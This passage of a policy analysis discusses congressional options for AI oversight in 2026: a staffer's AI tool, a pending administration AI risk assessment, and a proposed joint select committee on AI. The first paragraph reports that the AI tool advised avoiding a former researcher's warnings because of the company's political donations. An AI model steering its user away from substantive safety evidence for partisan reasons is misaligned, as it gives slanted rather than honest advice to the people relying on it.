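In September, a Jeffries staffer's AI program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", according to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026). It also suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating a former Anthropic researcher's warnings, because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he had not known about the program and never used its material, so its recommendations are poor evidence of his views.

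The Trump administration's assessment of AI could give the committees something to ask about early in the year. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It would be due around the end of January, when House committees may still be adopting their rules. A chair could invite Clayton to explain the findings, then ask the developers whether they had given his staff the records they refused to give Congress.

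A single committee on AI would reduce the competition for time. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes one with members from both chambers to address the danger of AI systems automating AI research. Neither Jeffries nor Schumer appears to have adopted the idea. Both chambers would have to agree to create the committee and decide whether it could issue subpoenas, so it would probably start work later than existing committees.
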